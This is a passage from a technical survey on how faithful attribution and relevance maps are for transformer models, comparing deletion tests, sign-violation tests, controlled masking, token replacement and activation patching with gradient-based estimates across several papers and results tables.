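The most common experiment is the deletion test. The experimenter computes a relevance map once, from the complete image, then masks pixels from most to least relevant and records the model's accuracy as the masked share grows. If the map ranks the pixels that the model depends on highest, accuracy should fall steeply. If the experimenter masks the least relevant pixels first instead, accuracy should stay high for as long as possible. The area under each curve is proportional to the model's average accuracy over the masking steps.

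In 2020, Chefer and colleagues ran both versions on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, masking between 10% and 90% of the pixels and using ViT-Base as the classifier. In 2021, they repeated the test with their second method, which multiplies the gradient by the attention weight rather than by a relevance score. The last column of the table gives the second area minus the first.

| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Difference |
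| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance propagation to the input | 41.94 | 43.49 | 1.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 7.46 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 21.56 |
| Relevance scores, last layer | 19.64 | 50.49 | 30.85 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 33.05 |
| First Chefer method (2020) | 17.03 | 54.16 | 37.13 |
| Second Chefer method (2021) | 17.32 | 54.61 | 37.29 |

A random order would give about the same area in both directions, so the difference would be close to zero. By that standard, relevance propagation to the input gave almost no information about which pixels mattered. Grad-CAM did little better, but it was designed for convolutional networks, and Chefer and colleagues had to adapt it by using the last attention layer as its feature map.

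Rollout did surprisingly well, given that it uses no gradient and produces the same map for every class. Each ImageNet photograph has a single label and often a single main object, so a map that highlights the object will usually highlight the evidence for the label too. The deletion test on these photographs is therefore poorly suited to detecting the advantage of a class-specific method.

In the 2020 paper, Chefer and colleagues replaced the gradient in their formula with the attention weight and kept everything else the same. The area under the curve rose from 17.03 to 18.23 when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and fell from 54.16 to 52.88 when they were removed last. Measured by the difference between the two areas, the gradient accounts for about 2.5 of the 4.1 points by which the full method beats rollout.

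This comparison may understate the gradient's value, because the relevance scores that remained in the formula also start from the chosen class and so still carry some class-specific information. Comparing rollout with the second method isolates the gradient better, since on ViT-Base they differ only in the gradient and the clipping. Adding these two steps lowered the first area by 2.73 and raised the second by 1.51. But Cui and Fan found that the gradients also shrink the entries of each layer's matrix so much that multiplying the matrices across layers hardly matters, and some of the gain could come from that.

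Some layers are much more useful than others. A map from the last layer alone scored 18.01, slightly worse than the full method. A map from one layer near the input scored far worse, at 27.33, presumably because the classification token has received little relevant information by that stage.

Chefer and colleagues also made maps for the correct class of each image instead of the class that the model predicted. This lowered the area from 17.03 to 16.04, as one would expect from a class-specific method. But the two maps are identical whenever the model's answer is correct, so the whole gain comes from images that the model got wrong. On those images, masking the evidence for the wrong class sometimes makes the model switch to the correct one. Accuracy then rises, which worsens the map's score even though the map correctly located the evidence for the model's prediction. Part of the gain may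 therefore come from how the test is scored.

The 2021 paper tested models that answer questions about pictures, removing either words or image regions from the input for 10,000 questions. One of the models, LXMERT, kept most of its accuracy after more than 80% of the image regions were removed, least relevant first. Accuracy fell steeply when the most relevant regions were removed first, but it stayed above zero even with every region gone, because the model still had the question and could often give a reasonable answer from it. When the question's words were removed instead, the two Chefer methods performed almost equally well.

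These results depend only on the order of the scores. A map in which one patch scores 0.9 and the next 0.1 gets the same result as a map in which they score 0.9 and 0.89, so a good area doesn't show that the scores accurately predict the size of an effect. The test also masks pixels cumulatively, so the image is already badly damaged by the middle of the ranking. Masking one more patch at that point may have a quite different effect from masking it in the complete image, where the gradient was taken.

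### Whether masked images are a fair test

The main objection to deletion tests is that they damage the image. If accuracy falls, the cause may be the loss of evidence, or the model may handle such unfamiliar images badly.

Comparing methods with each other helps, because each one masks the same number of pixels, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the holes have different shapes. If a map traces an object exactly, masking leaves a hole in the shape of the object, and a model might still recognise the object from its outline. A map with many scattered high scores leaves holes all over the image, which could disrupt the model's prediction even if the masked patches are unimportant.

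One remedy is to retrain the model on masked inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* as an additional check on explanations of language models. They report that the ranking of methods stayed the same but do not give the figures. However, the retrained model may use different evidence from the original, which is the model the map was supposed to explain.

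Researchers can also test a map without masking, by comparing it with human judgement. Chefer and colleagues did this on 4,276 ImageNet images in which people had outlined the object. Their 2020 method classified 79.70% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 73.54% for rollout and 64.44% for Grad-CAM. Without the gradient, their method classified 77.66% correctly. They also used film reviews in which people had marked the passages that support the verdict. The words their method scored highest for BERT overlapped more with the marked passages than the words scored highest by any of the other methods.

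Like the overlap scores for DEX-AR, these results measure agreement with people and can't establish what a model depends on. Chefer and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear whether a good map should cover the whole object or only the few places that decide the label. The second method's largest lead came on a test of this kind. When Chefer and colleagues used maps to outline the objects that DETR had detected, its average precision was 13.1, compared with 7.2 for the first method. For this test they lowered the required overlap between a map and the true outline from 0.5 to 0.2.

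### Whether the sign is right

Deletion tests say little about direction. A token with a large positive score should support the prediction, so removing it should make the model less confident. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, checked this one token at a time. For each input, they took the token whose score $w$ was largest in absolute value, removed it, and measured the fall in the model's confidence in its original answer:

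$$\Delta C = f(x) - f(x \text{ without the token})$$

If $w$ and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs, the explanation is wrong about the direction of the token's effect, which Liu and colleagues call a violation. They averaged the results over three ways of removing a token so that the results would depend less on any one kind of damaged input. They deleted the token, set its attention weights to zero, or replaced it with a mask token (a vector of zeros for an image region).

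The table gives violation rates for restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, news articles from AgNews, and questions about images from VQA 2.0. The Yelp and AgNews models are recurrent or convolutional networks with attention on top, similar to those Serrano and Smith tested.

| Score | Yelp | AgNews | VQA 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weight alone | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention weight with the sign of the gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
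| Attention weight times absolute gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention weight times gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The four rows separate two things that the gradient contributes. Since the test ignores signs when it picks a token, the first two scores always pick the token with the most attention, and the last two pick the token with the largest product.

Attention weights are never negative, so the error rate in the first row is the share of inputs for which removing the most-attended token made the model more confident. On Yelp, this share was 31%. Using the gradient's sign for the same token cut the error rate to 16%. Using the gradient to choose the token instead, but always treating its effect as positive, reduced errors by about as much. Using the gradient for both the choice and the sign cut the error rate to 2%.

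The sign was more reliable for tokens with a large product, as one would expect. A token that gets a lot of attention may still have almost no effect, and then a slight error in the estimate can reverse the sign. The violation test counts all sign errors equally, however small the change in confidence.

On VQA 2.0, removing the token with the largest product raised the model's confidence for 25% of inputs. The signed score got the direction wrong for only 6% of all inputs, so for at least 19% it correctly marked the strongest token as evidence against the answer. A map that clipped this product would show these tokens as irrelevant.

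One of the three kinds of removal, setting attention weights to zero, is close to the change that gradient times attention estimates. This may have made the method look slightly better than it is. But the error rates are too low for the method to have done badly on the other two kinds.

Transformers were much harder than the simpler models. Liu and colleagues averaged their results for two transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, over two sets of questions about images, and compared them with the simpler models' averages over all the datasets.

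| Score | Violations, simpler models | Violations, transformers | Fall in confidence, transformers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.425 | 0.468 | 0.028 |
| Attention weight alone | 0.309 | 0.454 | 0.136 |
| Gradient times input | 0.121 | 0.501 | 0.090 |
| Integrated gradients of the input | 0.095 | 0.419 | 0.120 |
| Gradient times attention | 0.069 | 0.287 | 0.127 |
| Rollout | – | 0.434 | 0.073 |
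| First Chefer method | – | 0.265 | 0.194 |
| Second Chefer method | – | 0.212 | 0.318 |

For transformers, the row for gradient times attention uses only the last attention layer. The last column comes from an ordinary deletion test, which removed the highest-ranked 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the drop in confidence.

The second Chefer method did best on both measures, which is useful support from researchers who did not help design it. But its scores are never negative, so its violation rate of 0.212 means that removing the token it ranked most important made the model more confident about one time in five. Gradient times input, which is popular for text, was no better than random at predicting whether removing a token would raise or lower the model's confidence.

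The sign test and deletion-type measures can disagree. In the last layer, gradient times attention violated the sign test far less often than attention alone, but removing its top-ranked tokens lowered the model's confidence slightly less than removing those ranked highest by attention alone. Liu and colleagues also grouped inputs by how often an explanation violated the sign test and found nearly the same scores on deletion-type measures in every group. These measures remove many tokens together, so a mistake about the first token barely affects the score.

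Liu and colleagues suspected that depth caused the poorer results on transformers, so they added nonlinear layers to the recurrent and convolutional models for Yelp and for a second set of sentences labelled by sentiment. Violations rose with the number of layers for almost every method. This fits the mathematical analysis, since gradient times attention is exact only when the later layers are linear. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap is due to depth, because Liu and colleagues didn't vary the depth of a transformer and tested transformers only on questions about images, the task that also had the highest violation rates in the first table.

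### Words and interventions in language models that write text

A language model that writes text makes a new prediction for every token, so an explanation must either cover one output token at a time or add up the scores for several. Two studies from 2026 measured how well rankings of input tokens match the effects of interventions in such models. Both used the gradient with respect to each token's input vector instead of the attention-weight gradient, so their rankings also reflect the routes through keys and queries.

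Pramanik and colleagues propose a score with three parts. The first is a version of rollout, weighted by the size of the value vectors, that limits the score to tokens whose information can reach the predicted word. The second is curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes around the token's vector. The third is how much the model's probabilities for the next word change when the token is masked.

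To test the resulting ranking, they replaced the information that highly ranked tokens send to the target position with information from a reference run. They then measured how much the log probability of the correct word dropped. This is a form of activation patching and doesn't delete the words themselves. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and these drops over 2,000 examples (1 means identical rankings).

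| Ranking | GPT-J 6B | Llama-3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradients with respect to tokens | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Rollout | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| HETA without the rollout ingredient | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Ranking from interventions alone | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| HETA | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Gradients ranked last on both models. On GPT-J, patching the five tokens with the largest gradients lowered the log probability by 0.067, compared with 0.143 for HETA's top five. About 35% of the top ten tokens by gradient had almost no effect when patched.

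Still, gradients look less poor compared with the ranking based on interventions alone. That ranking reached only 0.62, so even one measured effect was an imperfect guide to another. HETA also has an advantage over the gradient that comes from masking each token and running the model again, rather than from better calculus. A score that includes the result of one intervention should be better at predicting the result of another.

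Pramanik and colleagues attribute the weakness of gradients to saturation, using the example of a unit that outputs $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$. At $x_1 = x_2 = 0$ the slope is zero, but raising $x_1$ to 2.1 gives an output of 0.1. This example supports their criticism of gradients better than it supports their remedy of using curvature, because the function is flat around the starting point and its curvature there is also zero. Only a change to the input would reveal the effect. Curvature can help with smoother functions, which flatten out gradually.

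HETA's advantage is far larger on the measures that Pramanik and colleagues use for their main results than in an ordinary deletion test. On GPT-J and a task about related words separated by distracting sentences, HETA scored 10.3 on Soft-NC, more than five times the 1.87 for integrated gradients, while rollout scored 0.41. In the deletion test on the same model and task, HETA had a fairly small lead, scoring 0.60 compared with 0.52 for integrated gradients and 0.53 for rollout.

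Another of the paper's measures also has a problem, since its published definition evidently doesn't match the published numbers. The measure is defined as the share of relevance in the part of a paragraph that contains the answer, minus the share in an unrelated part. HETA's scores are never negative, so this difference can't exceed 1, but the paper reports a value of 4.80 for HETA on GPT-J.

### Partial masking and the number of words kept

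Soft-NC and a companion measure, Soft-NS, were meant to answer the objection that deleting words produces unnatural inputs. An experimenter masks words at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores, instead of removing a fixed share of them. For Soft-NS, a word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying. If the explanation is good, the important words mostly remain, and the model's output should change little. For Soft-NC, the same word has an 80% chance of being masked. A good explanation then removes most of the important words, and the output should change a lot.

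Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a serious flaw in this procedure. A method that gives every word a high score does well on both Soft-NS and Soft-NC, even if it ranks the words badly, because high scores keep more words for Soft-NS and remove more for Soft-NC.

Their results on film reviews, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, show the effect. Random scores kept an average of 80 words and had a Soft-NS of 0.132, compared with 18 words and 0.089 for integrated gradients. Random scores also beat every other established method in the comparison. This doesn't prove that HETA's large lead on Soft-NC has the same cause, but it makes that lead less trustworthy than the smaller one in the ordinary deletion test.

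The remedy is to make every method keep the same expected share of words. If $s_1, \dots, s_m$ are the scores of the $m$ words, all between 0 and 1, Huang and Chan raise each score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $\pi$ is the desired share. Squaring the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, for example, gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. The order stays the same, while the average falls from 0.5 to about 0.36. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and compare the areas under the resulting curves.

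With this control, the differences between methods became small. No method was clearly best at preserving the output. On short film-review sentences, most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words were kept or removed. Huang and Chan say it's unclear whether the rankings were wrong about the top few words or the models needed more context than a few words provide.

They also suggest running the test in two ways. In one, the model recomputes its attention from the altered input, as it normally would. In the other, the experimenter freezes the attention weights at their values for the original input, so masking a word changes the content it passes on but doesn't redirect attention to other words. The frozen version is a fairer test of gradient times attention, which also ignores changes in where attention goes. The normal version more directly tests whether the word mattered.

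The inputs remain unnatural in both versions. The procedure replaces a masked word's vector with zeros, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that the result may still be unlike anything real text would produce.

The same paper introduces an explanation method, Grad-ELLM, that is closely related to the attention-weight gradient. At each layer, it takes the gradient of the next token's class score with respect to the attention output $o$ at the last position, and gives input token $i$ the score

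$$H_i = \left[\lambda_i \sum_c \frac{\partial y}{\partial o_c}\, v_{ic}\right]^+$$

where $c$ runs over the entries of the vectors. The sum is the dot product that defines the attention-weight gradient. If $\lambda_i$ were the attention weight, this would be clipped gradient times attention. Grad-ELLM adds up the layers instead of multiplying them, which avoids the mixture of units described earlier.

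For $\lambda_i$, however, Huang and Chan use the match between query and key before the softmax, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, instead of the attention weight. They wanted a smoother map, and the softmax often concentrates nearly all the weight on a few tokens. In the film-review example from the first section, the attention scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 become 1, 0.61 and 0. The three words get 1.0, 2.5 and 0, compared with 0.6, 1.2 and −0.2 for gradient times attention. The word "slow" gets zero whatever its gradient, because it has the lowest attention score. The two methods can differ much more in a long prompt, since a token with almost no attention weight may still have a middling score before the softmax. Unlike gradient times attention, Huang and Chan's version doesn't estimate the effect of setting an attention weight to zero.

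Under the controlled version of Soft-NC, Grad-ELLM had the best average over five datasets on both models tested, Llama and Mistral. On one model it scored 0.919, against 0.779 for random scores and 0.768 for raw attention. Most of this lead comes from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, on which Grad-ELLM scored 2.398 and raw attention 1.574. Averaged over the other four datasets, raw attention scored slightly higher than Grad-ELLM, 0.567 to 0.550. On the other model, Grad-ELLM led narrowly with 0.520, against 0.507 for raw attention and 0.499 for random scores. Under the controlled version of Soft-NS, Grad-ELLM scored below raw attention on both models. So in these experiments, the gradient gave little consistent improvement across datasets.

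### Replacing a word with another of the same kind

A more direct way to keep an input natural is to replace what was removed with something ordinary. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) did this with four small language models, three from the Qwen3 family and one from Llama 3.2. Most of its prompts are artificial lists with entries such as "river: M", mixed with unrelated prose, and the model has to give the letter paired with a given word. The rest are questions about Wikipedia paragraphs that the model can answer by copying one word.

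In each prompt, they picked 12 tokens and replaced them one at a time with a random token of the same type, such as a letter with another letter or a filler word with another filler word. On the lists, they measured how much each replacement changed the difference between the class score of the correct answer and that of a letter that was never an answer. They tried two different replacements per token and averaged the sizes of the two changes.

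Using two replacements makes it possible to measure how much such results depend on the choice of substitute, which is rarely done. Across nine sets of prompts, the rank correlation between the effects of the two replacements was only 0.59 to 0.71, even though both were of the same type. On the artificial lists, leaving out the entries needed for the answer lowered the correlation to between 0.29 and 0.43. Much of the measured effect of unimportant tokens is therefore specific to the substitute, and no explanation computed from the original prompt alone could predict that part. Jin and colleagues roughly estimate that the highest correlation any method could achieve with the average of the two effects is about 0.86 to 0.91.

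Jin and colleagues' own method, RIFT, uses no gradients. It treats attention weights as the conductances of an electrical network and scores each token by the single route to the answer with the least total resistance. These scores correlated with the measured effects at 0.52 to 0.68. They fixed the prompts, the code and the three main comparisons before measuring any effects in the confirmation experiments. RIFT beat rollout, attention flow (a related way of adding up routes) and plain distance from the answer on all nine sets of prompts.

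In a further check on the seven artificial sets, gradient times input had a correlation of only 0.18 to 0.33. A very simple attention measure, the largest weight from the answer position to a token across all layers, did better, with a correlation of about 0.38 to 0.52, calculated from the differences that Jin and colleagues report. This reverses the result on the recurrent and convolutional classifiers, where gradient times input was much better than attention at predicting the direction of an effect.

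The task probably explains part of the reversal. To look up a letter in a list, a model mainly has to find the right entry and copy from it, so strong attention to a token is a good sign that the model is using it. A score that only marked the tokens in the relevant entries would have reached 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT on most of the artificial sets. The averaged effects also leave out direction, so a score gains nothing from getting the sign right. And if a head puts nearly all its weight on one entry, the gradient through that entry's key almost vanishes, even though a different word there could redirect the attention completely.

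The same experiments suggest that multiplying layers can bias a method's scores towards early tokens. In a model that writes text, each position can read only itself and earlier positions, so an early token has many more routes to the answer than a late one. With 28 layers, the token just before the answer position has 28 routes, and a token 100 positions back has about 3 × 10²⁷. Rollout adds up all the routes, and in the confirmation experiments its scores mostly tracked how early a token came, with a rank correlation between score and closeness to the answer of −0.91 to −0.54. The Chefer methods multiply layers in the same way. With entries as tiny as those found in ViT-Base, long routes would matter little, but a language model with larger entries could show the same bias.

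Jin and colleagues' prompts contained at most about 300 tokens, every answer was a single token, and the largest model had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. They didn't test gradient times attention. It might well do better than gradient times input on these lists, because it includes the attention weight, which was a good predictor by itself. However, it doesn't account for the new word's content.

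## Experiments that patch internal activations in language models

Removing a word changes value vectors, keys, queries and every later layer at once, so a failed deletion test doesn't show where the gradient's estimate went wrong. Activation patching changes one internal component and reruns the computation that depends on it. Researchers can then compare the gradient's estimate of that component's effect with the measured effect. In language models, they have traced the errors to saturated attention, effects that cancel, redundant tokens and curvature in later layers. One correction uses the attention-weight gradient itself, which is quite useful once the softmax is computed exactly.

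### Activation patching and its gradient estimate

Activation patching needs two prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, paired an original prompt $x$, which gives the city Barcelona and asks for its country, with a prompt $x'$ that does the same for Beijing. The experimenter runs the model on both, copies one activation $n$ from the Beijing run into the Barcelona run, and lets the later layers recompute. If the model becomes less confident in "Spain", that activation affected the answer. The measured effect $I(n)$ is the resulting change in the output of interest, $y$.

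The output can be a class score, a difference between two class scores or, as in most of the experiments below, a log probability. Because the replacement comes from a real run, the component never takes an artificial value such as zero, though its combination with the rest of the Barcelona run may be unusual. Some researchers copy in the opposite direction, from the Barcelona run into the Beijing run, to test whether the component is enough to restore the answer. The results can differ somewhat between the two directions.

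Each component needs its own run of the model, which quickly becomes expensive. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons to patch in Chinchilla 70B, treating each neuron at each position as separate. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces all these runs with a first-order estimate:

$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial n}$$

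The gradient is computed on the original prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every component in the model.

Apart from its sign, gradient times attention is the special case of attribution patching that estimates the effect of replacing an attention weight with zero. Errors that later layers cause in attribution patching can therefore also affect gradient times attention.

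Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching a component, on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They patched queries, keys, value vectors, head outputs and individual neurons to find their true effects. They then measured how many runs it would take to find the most influential components by checking them in the order each method ranked them. Attribution patching needed fewer runs than any of the gradient-free alternatives, such as patching random subsets or fixed blocks of components. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text.

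This is good evidence for using gradients to screen components. It is weaker evidence for reading a gradient map as a final result, because the screening procedure checks each candidate with a real intervention, and a relevance map normally has no such check. Because an overestimate therefore wastes only one run, Kramár and colleagues didn't count overestimates or compare predicted effect sizes with measured ones.

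### Saturated attention

Attribution patching most often missed important components among the keys and queries because of the softmax. When a token has nearly all of a head's attention weight or almost none, small changes to the softmax's inputs barely change that weight. The gradient through the softmax is therefore near zero, even though replacing a key can move the weight from one extreme to the other.

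Suppose a head reads two tokens, and the first token's attention score is 6 points higher than the second's, which gives the first token a weight of 0.9975. Suppose also that the attention-weight gradients are 4 and 1, and that everything after the head is linear. If patching the first token's key lowers its score by 12 points, its weight drops to 0.0025 and the class score falls by about 3.0. The gradient with respect to the key predicts a fall of only 0.09.

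Kramár and colleagues repair this by computing the softmax exactly and using a linear estimate only for what follows. They put the replacement query or key into the head, calculate the new attention weights $a'_j$, and multiply each change by the attention-weight gradient:

$$\hat I = \sum_j (a'_j - a_j)\, g_j$$

This formula is for a query. A key affects every position that attends to the token, so for a key they sum the same expression over those positions. In the example, the weights change by −0.995 and +0.995, and the formula gives the correct fall of about 3.0. With an efficient implementation, the repair for all keys and queries takes less computation than two forward passes.

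The repair also removes the dependence on convention described in the mathematical analysis. The changes in the weights sum to zero, so any shift shared by all the gradients $g_j$ cancels. The formula also keeps negative terms, and clipping them would make the estimate in the example wrong, because the second token's gain partly offsets the first token's loss.

On Pythia-12B and the city prompts, many of the worst misses were keys and queries whose replacement greatly changed the attention weights, and the repair corrected most of them. Kramár and colleagues show this in a plot of predicted and true ranks, but they don't give the rate of misses before the repair and after it. They recommend the repair for any study of attention components.

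Ordinary relevance maps can't use it directly because the new weights $a'_j$ depend on what replaces the original token, and a map computed from a single input has no replacement. Someone would first have to choose one, and the map would then explain the difference between the original input and the input with the replacement.

### Effects that cancel

A component can affect the output directly, through the residual connections, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. If the two effects have opposite signs, a small error in either can make the estimated total close to zero.

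Suppose a neuron's direct effect is +5 and its indirect effect is −4, for a true total of +1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a quarter, to −5, the estimated total is 0 and the neuron appears irrelevant. The same could happen to an attention weight in an early layer, since its gradient also combines direct and indirect effects.

To guard against this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, setting the gradient through that layer's contribution to zero each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the neuron, in layer 3, has a direct effect of 5 and an indirect effect of −5 that runs entirely through layer 7. Dropping layer 7 from the backward pass leaves the direct effect, 5. Dropping the neuron's own layer gives 0, and dropping any other layer gives 5 − 5 = 0. The formula divides the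 total by 11, one less than the number of layers, which gives about 0.45. This differs from the true effect but is large enough to put the neuron on the list for checking.

Kramár and colleagues examined three neurons in Pythia-12B whose effects plain attribution patching had badly underestimated and the repair had recovered. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as would happen if indirect effects cancelled most of the direct effect. The median ratio among neurons with a direct effect was 0.77. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect routes.

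The repair needs roughly one extra backward pass per layer, and it helps less when researchers average over many prompt pairs, because the cancellation usually occurs only for particular pairs. Taking absolute values also discards the sign, which is acceptable for a list of components to check but not for a map meant to separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

### Redundant tokens

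Edin and colleagues describe how suppressing one token at a time can miss its influence even when nothing is saturated. In their example from the mathematical analysis, two tokens with weights of 0.5 have the same value, so suppressing either one alone has no effect, but suppressing both does. They call this attention self-repair and compare it to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad of two soldiers. If only one soldier had held fire, the prisoner would still have died, so testing each soldier separately would wrongly suggest that neither contributed to the death.

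Their proof also covers the case where the attention-weight gradients are equal for all tokens whose weights exceed some small threshold, but may differ for the rest. For each token above the threshold, the gradient with respect to its attention score is then at most the product of the threshold, the token's own weight, and the summed differences between its attention-weight gradient and those of the tokens below the threshold. For example, if three tokens have weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 and attention-weight gradients of 1, 1 and 0, the score gradient for each of the first two is only about 0.005.

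The attention-weight gradient in that same layer is still 1, so gradient times attention doesn't miss the two tokens. But the problem does affect anything that acts through keys and queries, including earlier layers. For example, the gradient for an attention weight in layer 3 passes backwards through the softmax of every later layer, and redundancy there can shrink it.

To find out how common this is, Edin and colleagues searched seven language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Among the 1% of attention weights with the largest product of gradient and attention weight, they counted cases where at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal attention-weight gradients. Every input contained such cases, with averages ranging from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, suppressing the two highest attention scores together consistently had a larger effect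 than the sum of the effects of suppressing each one alone.

These counts show that redundancy is widespread, but they don't measure how much of a model's behaviour depends on it. Llama-3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so a 100-token input produces over 100,000 rows of attention weights. Edin and colleagues also chose the thresholds only to get a set of examples they could count.

Their fix recalculates the softmax during the backward pass with a higher temperature of 2, which makes the weights more even. The weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 become about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.07, and the gradients for the first two tokens are no longer close to zero.

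The full method, GIM, includes two further changes. The first treats the scaling factor in each normalisation step as a constant. Otherwise, when one component is removed, the normalisation amplifies the others, which hides the effect of removing it. The second halves the gradient where a model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180. Multiplying the input by its gradient gives 360, because this counts the contribution once through the query and again through the key.

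### Results on a shared benchmark

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025. The method being tested scores every connection between a model's components. The benchmark keeps only the highest-scoring connections, which form a circuit, and replaces the values passing through the rest with values from another input. It repeats this for circuits of different sizes and measures how much of the model's performance remains. The main score can exceed 1 because removing connections that reduce support for the right answer can make the circuit favour that answer more strongly than the full model does.

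The table shows the average over all models and tasks, along with three settings that have results from real interventions. In the names task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Method | Average | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
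| Plain gradients | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |
| Patching each connection separately | – | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |

On average, plain gradients did much better than random scores, but they did slightly worse than random on the names task with Qwen. Integrated gradients did much better than plain gradients, and GIM did better still.

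The last row shows a more surprising result. Patching each connection separately gives its exact individual effect, yet on Qwen this method did worse than GIM and, in the multiple-choice task, no better than plain gradients. The benchmark removes many connections together, and the exact effect of removing one does not always predict its effect when others are removed too. An estimate can therefore do well on this benchmark while being wrong about individual effects.

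GIM's lead was also specific to this score. GIM and integrated gradients were about equal on another score, which measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour and ignores whether each connection's score is positive or negative.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from handling redundant attention. Edin and colleagues left out each part of GIM in turn when using it to rank input words, and leaving out the softmax repair usually hurt performance the least. For Gemma-2 2B answering yes-or-no questions, removing the top-ranked words had an effect of 0.59 with the full method, 0.53 without the softmax repair, 0.37 without the fixed normalisation and 0.09 without the halving. They didn't repeat this test for circuits.

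Edin and colleagues accept that people don't always want a joint estimate. If a film review contains "superb" twice, deleting one of them may change little, while deleting both changes the verdict. The individual effect shows whether that one occurrence mattered, and the joint effect shows whether the praise did. GIM relies on the assumption that a change always affects all the competing attention scores together, which Edin and colleagues say may not hold for some inputs, models and changes.

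### Curvature in the rest of the network

A linear estimate is wrong whenever the output curves between the original activation and its replacement. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measure this curvature and use it to correct the estimate. If $\delta$ is the change in the activation, $\nabla y$ the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the output, then

$$I(n) = \delta \cdot \nabla y + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{higher-order terms}$$

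The first term is attribution patching. Zhang and Wang add the second, which they obtain from another backward pass without ever building the full matrix. They also use the ratio of the two as a reliability score:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\left|\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta\right|}{\left|\delta \cdot \nabla y\right|}$$

Curvature barely matters when the score is near zero, but when the score is near 1, the correction is about as large as the estimate and may reverse its sign.

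One example is a GPT-2 head that detects repeated names in the names task. Patching it has a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174, which ranks the head 27th. The second-order term adds 0.230, so the reliability score is 1.32, which clearly indicates that the first-order estimate is unreliable. The corrected estimate of 0.404 is about half the true effect, but it moves the head up to 12th.

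Zhang and Wang argue that most of the estimate's error comes from how the rest of the network responds rather than from the patched component itself. For neurons in the feed-forward layers of three models, the curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%.

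This comparison doesn't settle the question, because Zhang and Wang's local correction leaves out the rate at which the output responds to the neuron. By the chain rule, the neuron's own curvature has to be multiplied by that rate. Some of their other results suggest that the patched component can contribute a great deal to the error. On Pythia-410M, attribution patching had a median error of 35.2% when applied before a neuron's activation function and 4.3% when applied after it. Kramár and colleagues point out that replacing the neuron's value at either point has the same effect on the output. Only the activation function lies between the two points, so most of the error in the first case must arise there.

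The explanation is more convincing for head outputs, because there is no such function directly at the patched component. Even without the correction, attribution patching is fairly accurate for a typical head, with median errors of 4.1% to 7.4% in four models with up to 2 billion parameters. The correction lowered these errors to 0.5% to 1.3%, a reduction of 72–90%.

The median includes many heads that hardly matter, so the next table covers only the five heads with the largest true effects. Errors are given as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column shows the results of splitting the change in activation into five steps and correcting each one separately.

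| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On the names task, the correction removed most of the error for GPT-2 and Llama. On Pythia-410M, the change in activation was so large that a single correction overshot badly, and five steps only partly fixed this. On factual questions, the correction barely helped.

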